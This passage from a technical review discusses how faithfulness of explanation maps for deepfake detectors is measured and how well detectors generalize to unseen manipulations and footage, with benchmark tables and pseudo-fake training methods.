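Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object to removing patches cumulatively. By the time a tester reaches the lowest-ranked patches, the rest of the picture is gone, so the tester cannot see the effect of those patches alone. In one photograph of a bird, removing the top 30 per cent of pixels cut the network's confidence by more than 0.9 with every map they tried, including a random one. On larger sets of images, random maps scored better than some published methods under four common removal measures. This objection applies to tests that use a single curve. Su and Luo's subtraction gives random maps a score of zero on average, though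 it still removes patches cumulatively.

Their alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo. It sorts the pixels by their value on the map, divides them into ten equal groups, and replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour while leaving the rest intact. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher map value also caused at least as large a drop in confidence, SaCo adds the difference between their map values to a running total. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

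For example, three groups have map values of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers confidence by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. Removing the first group lowers confidence the most, which matches the map's ranking, so the differences between its map value and the other two, 3 and 5, are added. Removing the second group lowers confidence less than removing the third, which contradicts the ranking, so the difference between their map values, 2, is subtracted. Dividing by the sum of all three differences gives a score of (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

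Averaged over three vision transformers on ImageNet, attention weights from the last layer scored 0.18 and rollout scored 0.25. Weighting the last layer's attention by its gradients raised the score to 0.38, and doing so across all layers, as Chefer and colleagues do, raised it to 0.46. Gradients therefore helped more than tracing attention back through the layers, which agrees with Su and Luo's ranking of rollout below class-dependent methods.

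SaCo reduces the problem of unfamiliar pictures but doesn't remove it, because a tenth of the image is still a flat colour. The best method scored 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty, so scores from tests with different numbers of groups are not comparable. SaCo also tests groups only one at a time. If either half of a seam is enough for the model to detect a fake, covering one half won't change the model's output, and SaCo would give a lower score to a map that correctly marked both.

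### The dispute over attention weights

Both tests give low scores to maps made from attention weights alone. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), an older paper on text models, helps interpret these scores. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use one attention layer to weight the results. They reasoned that if the weights explained the decision, the words with high weights should be the ones whose removal changes the output, and moving the weights to other words should change it too.

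Neither held consistently. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the effect of deleting a word and 0.37 with gradients. On posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. That correlation was much higher, around 0.65 on both datasets, in simple networks that process each word separately. Mixing information between words seems to weaken the correlation, and a transformer mixes information between tokens in every layer.

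For the second test, they changed only the attention weights of a trained network. The network had given one review a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative, with much of the attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A reader shown the second set would have got a different and implausible explanation of the decision.

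Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second argument. They argued that a network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand do not belong to any network that someone could have trained. They also argued that attention may be one of several explanations, and that another explanation does not refute it.

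They proposed four checks:

- *Equal weights.* They trained networks that had to weight every word equally. On one news task the F1 score hardly moved, from 96.4 to 96.0, while on predicting diabetes from hospital notes it fell from 77.5 to 70.6. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of positive cases found.) Where attention makes no difference to performance, its weights cannot explain much.
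- *Retraining.* They trained the same network from eight random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one set of short reviews they were stable, but for one class in the diabetes data they varied a great deal.
- *Borrowed weights.* They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word alone. On the diabetes task it scored 75.3 with borrowed weights, 69.9 with weights it learned itself and 40.4 with equal weights.
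- *A trained adversary.* They trained a whole second network to make similar predictions with attention as different as possible. It succeeded, though with less extreme differences than Jain and Wallace had found. Its weights were worse guides for the simple network on three of four tasks, and as good as the originals on the fourth.

The borrowed-weights result is good evidence that attention picks out useful words. It doesn't show that the original network's decision on a given text depended on those words, which is what a reviewer wants to know from a relevance map. The two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest, since both accept that attention correlates only weakly with the effect of removing a word.

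The equal-weights check would be worth running on a deepfake detector with temporal attention. A developer could train a second copy that gives every frame the same temporal weight. If both copies had the same AUC on lip-sync fakes, a temporal attention map would not explain how the detector catches them.

### Tests on deepfake detectors

Gowrisankar and Thing (2024), in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, replaced masking with faint noise designed to fool the detector. The attack tries many small random patterns, estimates which changes push the output towards "real", and adds them step by step, changing only the regions that the map marks. If those regions matter to the decision, altering them should change the output from "fake" to "real". Their version takes the map from the genuine video and attacks the same regions in its fake,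 so it requires both videos.

Tsigos and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2024 by explaining the fake itself. They divided each face into about 50 segments and attacked the top one, two or three on each map, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. The detector was EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on FF++. Its accuracy on 1,270 frames made with DeepFakes was 97.8 per cent before the attack. Attacking the top three segments reduced it to 24.5 per cent with LIME's maps, 57.1 with those from Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) and 68.6 with those from RISE, which covers the picture with thousands of random masks and averages the ones that leave the score high.

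LIME's lead may be partly due to the test's design, because LIME scored the same segments that the attack used, while the other methods' values had to be averaged over them. The group also gives no result for three randomly chosen segments, so it is hard to say how much of each drop is due to using the maps to choose segments.

When the group ran both versions of the test on the same smaller sample, they produced different rankings. The table shows the detector's accuracy on the DeepFakes frames after each attack. Lower accuracy is better for the map.

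| Map method | Map made from the fake (Tsigos and colleagues) | Map made from the original (Gowrisankar and Thing) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 10.1 | 36.7 |
| SHAP | 17.7 | 24.7 |
| SOBOL | 33.5 | 22.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 46.2 | 32.9 |
| RISE | 53.8 | 28.5 |

Like LIME, SHAP and SOBOL alter parts of the picture, but they divide the credit among those parts differently. LIME ranks best on the first test and worst on the second. The tests measure different things, because a detector may call an original real based on regions that play no part when it calls the copy fake. An analyst with a suspected fake needs a map that explains the fake verdict.

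In 2025, Tsigos and colleagues used the same kind of noise to make the maps. They generated a version of the face that looks almost unchanged but which the detector classifies as real, and filled the altered regions from it instead of with grey or blur. On NeuralTextures frames, attacking LIME's top three segments reduced accuracy to 19.7 per cent with the original filling and 5.6 per cent with the new one. RISE also improved on those frames, but became worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap. They say that making and testing the maps do not overlap, because one attack covers the whole image and the other only a few segments. But both use the same technique, so a map that finds where this noise works best has an advantage in a test that applies it. Those places may be where the detector is vulnerable to noise rather than where it found the forgery.

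Removal tests can also be unreliable when good detectors give fakes scores very close to 1. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) found that, for this reason, an ordinary removal test ranked maps in the opposite order to every other measure. Removing a vital patch may lower a good detector's score only from 0.999 to 0.99, while a poor detector's score can drop from 0.6 to 0.5 after a much smaller change inside the network.

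Biswas therefore divided the face into an 8 by 8 grid, removed one square at a time, and computed the rank correlation between the squares' Grad-CAM values and the resulting drops in fake-score. Rank correlation uses only the order of the drops, so it is unaffected when fake-scores are compressed near 1. The detectors were trained on face swaps and tested on the output of 20 generators. Faithfulness, measured this way, rose almost linearly with AUC (correlation 0.94). Grad-CAM predicted the effect of removal for face-swap programs such as SimSwap (AUC 94.8), but not for the lip-sync program Wav2Lip (AUC 47.0).

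Biswas tested explanations only on convolutional networks, but if the result also holds for transformers, a map is least informative for unfamiliar fakes, where a reviewer most needs help. The measure itself may also produce part of the result. When a detector gives a fake a score of 0.02, the score can hardly fall any further, and the ranking of 64 tiny changes may be mostly noise.

Another approach compares the map with the area that the forgery software changed. In *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection*, either the Grad-CAM map or a second map of compression flaws overlapped meaningfully with the known manipulation mask in 82 per cent of correctly classified fakes. That figure is easier to reach because an overlap with either map counts as a success.

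Face-swap masks are also large, and can fill about 59 per cent of a crop 1.3 times as wide and as tall as the face. If a map highlights a fifth of the crop, its overlap with the mask (shared area divided by combined area) is 0.34 when every highlight falls inside the mask and about 0.18 when the highlights are scattered at random. Any map centred on the face scores close to the maximum, whatever the detector relied on. NeuralTextures provides a stricter test because it changes only the mouth region. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) compares highlighted and altered passages over time, using recordings that are only partly fake. A comparable set of partly altered videos would show whether a temporal map highlights the altered passages.

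Even perfect agreement with the mask shows only that the map highlights the forged area. The detector's decision may depend on something else within that area. *Why Fake?* (2026) tests the link between the map and the decision by changing features inside the network. It represents a face's internal features as a neutral base plus amounts of several learned concepts. It then replaces one face's concept amounts with another's and checks whether the prediction changes to match the second face. This avoids masking pixels, but the combined features may be ones that no real image would produce.

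### Whether maps help people

Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, criticized existing measures for leaving out the user and proposed scores for a heatmap's visual quality and informativeness. These scores do not show whether a reviewer reaches the right verdict more often with the map than without it.

User surveys don't settle this question either. *LayLens* (2025) gave 15 people ten manipulated images each, along with written explanations and a plausible reconstruction of the original. Participants preferred the simplified explanations in 65.3 per cent of cases, and 80 per cent said the experience made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Because all the images were manipulated, the survey could not show whether participants got better at telling real from fake, and it would be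 harmful if they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) shows why the two need separate measurement. People judged audiovisual deepfakes, received feedback on each item and judged again. They improved, but many errors persisted, new ones appeared, and confidence often did not match accuracy. The paper suggests highlighting suspicious evidence for reviewers but did not test this. It calls for controlled experiments that also measure whether people rely on the detector when they should.

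A useful experiment would include real videos and cases where the detector is wrong. One group would see only the score, another the score and the map, and a third the score and a map taken from a different video. If the second and third groups did equally well, any advantage over the first group would not come from the map's content.

### Named measurements

A developer can also avoid maps by giving the classifier named measurements as input. In *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling*, Benhama, Allili and Hamadene (2026) track one face through 20 consecutive frames and compute 68 measurements in each. Of these, 18 describe colour and lighting, 24 describe skin texture, 14 describe the geometry of the face and 12 describe traces of compression. They include the width of the mouth opening, the difference in brightness between the two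 halves of the face, and breaks in the contour of the jaw. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, takes the resulting 20-by-68 table as input and outputs a fake-score.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the system reached an F1 of 98.0 on FF++ and 91.0 on Celeb-DF v2. The Celeb-DF v2 score is therefore not comparable with those of detectors trained on FF++. After training on four datasets, the system scored 89.5 on WildDeepfake, a collection of internet videos that it had not trained on.

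Benhama's group describes the system as explainable without any map. The inputs are explainable, but the LSTM combines 1,360 of them in ways that no one can see directly. To learn which inputs produced a particular score, an analyst would have to remove or alter them, much as with patches.

Named measurements do make it easy to test whole groups of evidence. Leaving out the compression measurements lowered F1 on WildDeepfake from 89.5 to 85.6, the largest loss, and leaving out geometry lowered it to 87.3, the smallest. Relying heavily on compression is risky because uploading a genuine video twice leaves extra compression traces, just as saving an altered one does. A developer can see this risk far more easily in a list of measurements than in a heatmap, where compression has no particular location.

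### Written explanations

Multimodal language models, which take in both pictures and text, can give a verdict with reasons in ordinary sentences, as EDVD-LLaMA (2025) does for video and X2-DFD also does. A sentence about teeth that change shape is easier to use than a bright patch over the mouth on an attention map, and a reviewer can check it against the video.

A model's written explanation may have little to do with its verdict. The model can label a face fake because of the image's sharpness, then mention teeth because explanations in its training data often do. In *X2-DFD*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) partly address this by measuring and ranking which signs of forgery their model can detect before they build the training explanations. This should reduce mentions of flaws the model cannot detect, but it does not establish that the verdict on a given face depended on the flaw mentioned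 in the explanation.

Researchers grade such explanations in ways that mostly reward plausibility. For *XPlainVerse* (2026), a large benchmark, annotators described the visible cues that made an edited image appear manipulated, and participants rated explanations for qualities such as specificity and unsupported claims. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) grades entries built on that benchmark on classification and on their explanations' simplicity, grounding and similarity in meaning to reference texts. A system could closely match a human description even if it reached its verdict using different evidence. A better check is to edit the video. If the explanation cites the teeth, the tester can replace the mouth with the same region from the original video and see whether both the verdict and the explanation change.

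### What a map is good for

Maps are most useful for finding shortcuts, because a suspicion is enough to begin testing. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), even attention weights can expose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its data, if someone knows which part is right. When maps of many videos are bright in the same corner, the developer can blur that corner in all the test videos and measure the AUC again. This test supplies the evidence, so an imperfect map matters less.

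Faults in preprocessing show up in the same way. Benhama's group, for example, pad face crops with black strips to make them square. If a transformer trained on such crops had maps that were bright on the strips, its score might depend on the shape of the box around the face. The crops beneath the maps also show when the software has cut out the wrong person or a poster on the wall.

A pair of maps can narrow a reviewer's search from a ten-minute video to the mouth in a few seconds of footage. The reviewer should then go to the original file, where the face may have many times more pixels than in the detector's crop, and look for a flaw that is convincing without the map.

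None of these uses requires the detector to be right, and a faithful map can't show that it is. Suppose a detector has learned that fakes have sharp, studio-like skin. Its map is bright on the cheeks, covering the cheeks lowers the fake-score, and the map passes both the removal test and SaCo. The map is accurate, but the rule is bad, so a new fake made from a blurred video frame would get a low score. The map for "fake" might explain that low score just as faithfully. Biswas's correlation between faithfulness and AUC doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from detectors trained on one kind of fake, not from detectors that had learned a shortcut like this one. To find out whether the rule works on other fakes, a tester needs videos with known labels, and with faces, software and footage that differ from those in training.

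## Testing on manipulations and footage the detector has not seen

The mildest test on unfamiliar fakes is a cross-manipulation test on FF++, which leaves one of the dataset's four manipulation methods out of training. Nguyen and colleagues compiled published results from such tests. The last column of the table gives each detector's AUC on Celeb-DF v2 after training on FF++.

| Detector | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures | Celeb-DF v2 |
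|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 93.9 | 51.2 | 86.8 | 79.7 | 73.7 |
| LipForensics | 99.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 82.4 |
| FTCN | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 95.6 | 86.9 |
| RealForensics | 100 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 86.9 |
| AltFreezing | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 89.5 |
| NACO | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 89.5 |

Xception, which classifies single frames, scores 51.2 on FaceSwap, about chance level, even though its training set included another face swap method, DeepFakes. The other five detectors use sequences of frames. LipForensics, which uses only the mouth region, drops to 90.1 on FaceSwap, while the remaining four stay above 95 on every held-out method.

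Those four then lose 9 to 12 points on Celeb-DF v2, so a new manipulation method on the same footage was a mild test for them. In that test, the real videos resemble the training videos as closely as they do in an in-dataset test. A detector that has learned what real FF++ videos look like can give a higher fake score to any video that differs from them, whatever software produced it.

### Newer face swaps on the same footage

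Newer forgery software makes the test harder. The *DF40* dataset (2024) covers 40 forgery techniques in four categories: face swapping, reenactment, entirely synthetic faces and face editing. Some of its fakes were made from FF++ footage. *Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug-and-Play* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which also described facial features drifting between frames, used eight of DF40's face-swapping techniques to test detectors trained on FF++. SBI, in the table, is a detector trained only on self-blended images, a kind of pseudo-fake.

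| Face-swap program | AltFreezing | SBI | Yan and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGAN | 95.8 | 80.3 | 96.4 |
| BlendFace | 95.1 | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| UniFace | 94.7 | 72.4 | 96.0 |
| Inswap | 92.7 | 71.2 | 93.7 |
| MobileSwap | 85.1 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| FaceDancer | 83.6 | 59.4 | 91.2 |
| SimSwap | 79.7 | 70.1 | 93.1 |
| e4s | 60.5 | 75.0 | 98.0 |
| Mean | 85.9 | 76.6 | 94.2 |

AltFreezing averaged 98.6 on the four FF++ methods but only 85.9 on these eight, even though the footage was familiar, and its score on e4s was not far above chance.

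*DBCF* (2026) also found marked differences between five DF40 face-swap programs. It suggests this is because modern, high-fidelity programs preserve more of the original face and leave weaker, more localised traces. But e4s is the program AltFreezing detects worst and Yan's detector detects best, so how hard a program is to detect also depends on what each detector has learned to find.

Small differences in scores between papers mean little here. Nguyen and colleagues report a score of 86.6 for SBI on MobileSwap, almost 9 points below what Yan and colleagues report for the same detector and program.

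Other researchers use DF40 to compare categories of manipulation. *Fine-Grained DINO Tuning with Dual Supervision for Face Forgery Detection* (2025) presents a detector with an AUC of 99.56 on FF++. In tests on 12 DF40 methods, it beat earlier detectors on face swaps, reenactment and synthetic faces. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* uses a stricter design that trains the detector on one category and tests it on all four, with 32 methods and only FF++ footage.

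A test category can be narrower than its name suggests. In the held-out set of *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026), all the reenactment fakes come from one program, HeyGen, and all the face swaps come from another, DeepFaceLab. A difference in detector performance between the two categories could therefore be due to the programs rather than the types of manipulation. The set's 31,233 images are stills, so they cannot test whether a detector uses changes over time.

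### New footage as well

Cross-dataset tests change both the footage and the software used to manipulate it. Yermakov and colleagues ran their detector, GenD, and the released versions of Effort and Forensics Adapter on the same test videos. All three detectors use a CLIP encoder and were trained on FF++.

| Test set | What differs from FF++ | GenD (CLIP) | Effort | Forensics Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
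| FF++ | Nothing | 98.0 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| Celeb-DF v2 | Celebrity interviews, improved face swap | 94.6 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| DFDC | Paid actors, eight methods | 86.4 | 85.4 | 87.3 |
| Celeb-DF++ | Celebrity interviews, 22 methods | 85.9 | 78.7 | 75.6 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | Webcam recordings, lip-sync, face swap and avatars | 77.7 | 64.4 | 72.8 |

The detectors' ranking changes between datasets. Forensics Adapter scores highest on Celeb-DF v2 and DFDC but lowest on Celeb-DF++, which has more varied fakes. A developer who chose a detector by its Celeb-DF v2 score would have picked Forensics Adapter, whose score drops 20 points on Celeb-DF++.

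These figures still improve on those of earlier transformers. ISTVT, the 2023 detector with separate attention over space and time, scored 84.1 on Celeb-DF v2 and 74.2 on DFDC. Nguyen's group lists the second score under the smaller preview version of DFDC, along with TALL's 76.8, which Yan's group lists under the full dataset. Yan's group gives much lower figures for ISTVT, 60.6 and 55.1, but the same table lists AltFreezing's 89.5 under the name ViViT, so its labels are unreliable.

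The drop from 98.0 to 77.7 has no single identifiable cause, because FF++ and DeepSpeak v2 differ in forgery software, manipulation types, people, cameras, compression and face resolution.

Separating the effect of new manipulation software from that of new footage would take four test sets, one for each combination of old or new software with old or new footage. If the score dropped only with the new software, the new footage could not be the cause. The tests would also need to control for identity, because the same program may work better on some faces than on others.

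Testing each dataset separately can also hide a failure. Suppose a detector gives the real videos in one dataset a score of 0.1 and the fakes 0.3, and gives the real videos in a second dataset 0.6 and the fakes 0.8. Its AUC is 100 per cent on each dataset. But every real video in the second dataset scores higher than every fake in the first, so the AUC is zero when those two groups are tested together.

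*Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection* (2026) uses a metric called Cross-AUC, which scores a detector over pairs of datasets. Five test datasets give 20 ordered pairs, and the paper reports the lowest value and the standard deviation along with the overall score. The lowest value is particularly useful to someone whose videos come from many sources, because a good average can hide a poor score on one pair.

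### Changing only the fakes

Celeb-DF v2 and Celeb-DF++ allow a cleaner comparison than most datasets because they share their real test videos. Li and colleagues tested 24 detectors, all trained on FF++, on both datasets. The average video-level AUC fell from 80.9 on Celeb-DF v2 to 73.8 on Celeb-DF++, and the drop must come from the difference in fake videos.

| Detector trained on FF++ | Celeb-DF v2 | Celeb-DF++ | Change |
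|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 95.7 | 75.1 | −20.6 |
| ProDet | 92.6 | 73.6 | −19.0 |
| Effort | 93.8 | 85.1 | −8.7 |
| SBI | 79.4 | 73.4 | −6.0 |
| Xception | 81.6 | 79.1 | −2.5 |

Forensics Adapter and ProDet, two of the best detectors on Celeb-DF v2, lost the most performance and scored below Xception, which dates from 2019. Forensics Adapter learns to find blending traces, and ProDet trains partly on pseudo-fakes. Part of the recent progress on Celeb-DF v2 may therefore come from better detection of the blending traces left by face swaps, the only type of fake in that dataset.

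Effort scores 85.1 here but 78.7 in the results of Yermakov's group. Li's group averages the AUCs of the 22 methods, whereas Yermakov's group pools all the fakes. Most methods contribute 200 test videos, but each talking-face method contributes 300, so pooling gives talking faces 40 per cent of the weight instead of 32. This change in weighting can explain at most about 4 points of the 6.4-point gap. Differences in preprocessing may explain the rest.

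To compare types of manipulation, Li's group retrained eight detectors on the original Celeb-DF face swap and tested them on the 21 other methods. The table shows their results averaged over the seven methods of each type.

| Detector trained on one face swap | Other face swaps | Reenactment | Talking face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 96.4 | 86.2 | 70.6 |
| CLIP | 78.0 | 69.3 | 56.0 |
| Xception | 69.9 | 80.9 | 66.2 |
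| Mean of all eight | 75.2 | 78.0 | 63.1 |

Talking faces were the hardest type of manipulation on average. The two transformers, Effort and CLIP, did best on face swaps, the type they had trained on, and worst on talking faces. But Xception, like the average of all eight detectors, did better on reenactment than on face swaps from outside the training data. Training on a type of manipulation therefore does not guarantee better scores on that type.

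Detection scores varied more between individual programs than between types of manipulation. Among face swaps, the eight detectors averaged 89.4 on MobileFaceSwap and 62.9 on GHOST. Among reenactment programs, they averaged 91.3 on HyperReenact and 65.5 on LivePortrait. On two talking-face programs, EchoMimic and SadTalker, they averaged 46.3 and 45.7, so the fakes tended to get slightly lower fake-scores than the genuine interviews. A single figure for "reenactment" or "talking face" therefore depends heavily on which programs the dataset's makers chose.

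Fakes made with some programs seem to be hard to detect on more than one set of footage. Yan's and Li's groups both tested UCF, a detector that tries to separate features common to all forgeries from those specific to one method. Of the five face-swap programs that both groups included, UCF scored highest on MobileFaceSwap and lowest on SimSwap in each set of results. Yan's group trained and tested it on FF++ footage, and Li's group used celebrity interviews. With one detector and five programs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the program itself.

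The Celeb-DF++ results also show that familiar footage can matter less than varied fakes. The same eight detectors average 76.6 on Celeb-DF++ after training on FF++, but only 72.1 after training on Celeb-DF, whose interviews come from the same collection as the test videos. The first figure includes the original Celeb-DF swap, which raises it by less than half a point. FF++ has four manipulation methods, including two for reenactment, while Celeb-DF has one, so the wider range of fakes probably outweighed the unfamiliar footage. The two training sets also differ in other ways, such as how well they were made.

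### Newer datasets are not always harder

Yermakov's group found no steady rise in difficulty across datasets from 2019 to 2025. GenD with CLIP had its highest score, 99.6, on DFDM, from 2022. It scored 86.4 on the much older DFDC and between 89.6 and 97.8 on the three datasets from 2024.

A dataset's publication year may not match the age of its forgery software. All five methods in DFDM use autoencoders, like the DeepFakes method in FF++, so a detector trained on FF++ has already learned from similar fakes. Still, GenD with CLIP scored lowest on the two 2025 datasets and KoDF, a Korean dataset from 2021. The results rule out a steady trend by publication year, but fakes made with current software may still be harder to detect.

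Yermakov and colleagues also trained separate models on FF++, on FFIW from 2021 and on DeepSpeak v2 from 2025. The DeepSpeak model did well on its own test set but poorly on older datasets, including FF++, DFDM and Celeb-DF v2. The FF++ model was competitive or better on a wider range of datasets, including many recent ones. They conclude that new fakes do not present all the difficulties of old ones, and that a training set should include both old and new fakes.

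That advice is sensible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of age. Everyone in DeepSpeak v2 is talking to a webcam, so the dataset covers a narrow range of footage as well as a narrow range of years. Running the 2025 programs on the FF++ source videos and training on the results would show whether the software or the footage was responsible.

### Fully generated video

Fully generated video differs most from the footage used to train a face-based deepfake detector. The preprocessing finds no face in a landscape clip, so the detector returns no score. When a clip does show a person, the whole face crop is generated, and the detector has no genuine region to compare with a manipulated one.

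The timing of the errors may also differ. In *MTOR*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) averaged the tokens of each frame and measured how similar the averages were from one frame to the next. The similarity was higher and varied less in generated videos than in real ones, a pattern they call temporal over-regularity. Used alone, six measurements of this pattern gave an average AUC of 94.6 on five benchmarks of fully generated video.

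Frame-by-frame face swapping produces flicker, whereas a fully generated clip can be very smooth. A detector that has learned to treat irregular change as a sign of forgery could therefore give such a clip a lower fake-score than a real recording. This prediction combines two separate findings, and a developer could test it by running a detector such as FakeSTormer on generated clips of people talking.

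The closest measurements are of general image detectors, which train on generated pictures of all kinds. In *Video as Natural Augmentation*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on four image benchmarks and on frames from four benchmarks of generated video. Accuracy was lower on the video frames, falling from 82.3 to 69.5 per cent for a version of Effort for generated images, from 91.2 to 70.6 for B-Free, and from 80.3 to 51.7 for NPR, which looks for fine pixel patterns.

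The group traces the drop partly to ordinary video processing. Compression and motion blur remove the fine detail where image detectors look for traces. Most video also uses brightness values from 16 to 235 instead of the full 0 to 255, which changes the pixel statistics. Video generators also add their own patterns. A detector that the group trained on both images and video frames reached 90.4 on the video benchmarks and 94.1 on the image benchmarks, though it also differed from the others in its encoder and training data.

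Face detectors trained on FF++ have already seen compressed video, so compression alone should hurt them less than it hurt the image detectors. The missing seam and the different behaviour over time are more likely to be the problem.

### Training on faces blended with themselves

One way to prepare for unknown forgery software is to train without any. Shiohara and Yamasaki introduced self-blended images in 2022. Software makes each one from a single real frame:

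1. It makes a copy of the frame and alters it slightly, for example by changing its colour, sharpness or position.
2. It uses facial landmarks to draw a mask M over the face, then randomly deforms the mask and softens its edge.
3. It mixes the two pictures pixel by pixel, as M × altered + (1 − M) × original.
4. It labels the mixture fake and the untouched frame real.

If a pixel has a brightness of 140 in the original and 150 in the altered copy, the result is 150 where the mask M is 1, 145 where M is 0.5, and 140 where M is 0. The network has to find this slight mismatch. Both examples show the same person and room, filmed with the same camera, so it cannot use these to tell them apart. There are also no artefacts from a forgery program for it to memorise.

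Nguyen's group extended the method to self-blended videos by keeping the random settings constant through each clip and smoothing the landmarks. These two steps brought a large gain on Celeb-DF v2 compared with blending every frame independently. The gain held across all six of the group's test datasets, where the average rose from 51.1 to 85.1.

The table shows the effect of training the same TimeSformer network on different fakes. For the last row, the group also blanked out vulnerable patches and added FakeSTormer's spatial and temporal branches.

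| Training | Celeb-DF v2 | DFD | DFDC preview | DFDC | WildDeepfake | DiffSwap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ fakes | 61.5 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 71.6 | 63.2 |
| Self-blended videos | 90.7 | 95.7 | 87.9 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 92.9 | 85.1 |
| All components | 92.4 | 98.5 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 96.9 | 87.8 |

Replacing the FF++ fakes with pseudo-fakes accounts for 21.9 of the 24.6 points gained. The first row is a weak baseline, though, and FF++ fakes can still be good training material. Even Xception reaches 73.7 on Celeb-DF v2 after training on FF++, and GenD reaches 94.6. FakeSTormer's training adjusts every layer, an approach that left CLIP near chance when Yermakov's group tried it on FF++. GenD avoids this problem by adjusting very little of the network, and FakeSTormer avoids it by making the training examples harder to memorise.

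The gain from pseudo-fakes also depends on the dataset. It is 29.2 points on Celeb-DF v2 but only 5.7 on WildDeepfake, the one set of videos collected from the internet.

Yan and colleagues built a different kind of pseudo-fake around the drift of facial features. For every frame, their software draws a new random rotation, scale and shift, and warps a copy of the picture accordingly. It then blends in only the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, using for each feature the mask

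M = 1 − min(distance/f, 1)

where the distance runs from the pixel to the nearest landmark and f sets how far the blending extends. With f at 20 pixels, a pixel 5 pixels from a landmark gets a weight of 0.75, and one 20 or more pixels away keeps its original value. Because the settings change in every frame, the features move slightly even when the head is still.

Nguyen's group objects that changing the landmarks independently in each frame exaggerates the movement, and that good deepfakes are smoother. Yan's results do not support this objection. With a CLIP encoder, the scores on Celeb-DF v2 were 90.2 for fixed self-blending, 94.7 for drifting features and 95.1 for the two together. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because Yan's method moves only a few features by small amounts, while the independently blended frames that failed for Nguyen's group shifted the whole altered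 area.

On WildDeepfake, Yan's pseudo-fakes raised the AUC only from 84.2 to 84.8. The largest improvement, from 79.4 to 84.2, came from adding a small trainable module that processes space and time separately. Both groups gained much less from pseudo-fakes on internet videos than on Celeb-DF v2. Internet videos may contain other kinds of flaws, or repeated compression may have erased the seams.

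### When there is no seam

Blended pseudo-fakes prepare a network for fakes that have a seam, and software that generates the whole frame may leave none.

FakeSTormer's training target, B = 4M(1 − M), cannot distinguish a frame that is altered everywhere from a real one. In the altered frame, M is 1 for every pixel, so B is 0 throughout, just as it is in a real frame. The spatial and temporal branches would therefore have no altered regions to learn from. The classifier could still learn from such a frame, but only to label a slightly recoloured photograph as fake, which would be undesirable in a detector that has to accept ordinary edited footage.

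The sharp drops of Forensics Adapter and ProDet on Celeb-DF++ fit this explanation, because many of that dataset's reenactment and talking-face programs generate the full frame. But the explanation is incomplete, because SBI scored only 59.4 on FaceDancer, which is a face-swap program. Training on seams can also fail when the software hides its seam well or leaves one unlike those in the pseudo-fakes.

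FakeSTormer's average of 87.8 does not establish how well it detects other manipulations, since face swaps dominate its six test sets. A better test would run the three versions of the network from the ablation on videos made by reenactment and talking-face programs and report the results for each type separately. Regardless of the results, a developer who expects such videos should add examples of them to the training set instead of relying on blending alone.

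### Results from late 2026

Published scores are hard to compare because each group prepares its videos differently. In *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Collins, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ran six released detectors through one pipeline on 17 datasets that none of the detectors had trained on. They compared these with three versions of their own detector, which uses the DINOv3 encoder. All were trained on FF++ and tested on new footage.

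| Detector | Mean AUC on 17 datasets |
|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, best version | 92.82 |
| Collins and colleagues, normalisation layers only | 91.97 |
| GenD (DINOv3) | 91.58 |
| GenD (Perception Encoder) | 91.06 |
| GenD (CLIP) | 90.40 |
| Effort | 88.04 |
| Forensics Adapter | 87.22 |
| FakeSTormer | 80.66 |

The new detector trains on pairs, each made up of a real frame and the fake made from it. As in GenD, the network scales the summary vector of each frame to length 1. One part of the training penalty is

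max(0, m − ‖z_fake − z_real‖)²

where the z's are the two vectors and m is 1.5. Vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. If a pair is 0.5 apart, the penalty is 1, and once the distance reaches 1.5 it disappears. This pushes the network to separate two frames that share almost everything except the manipulation.

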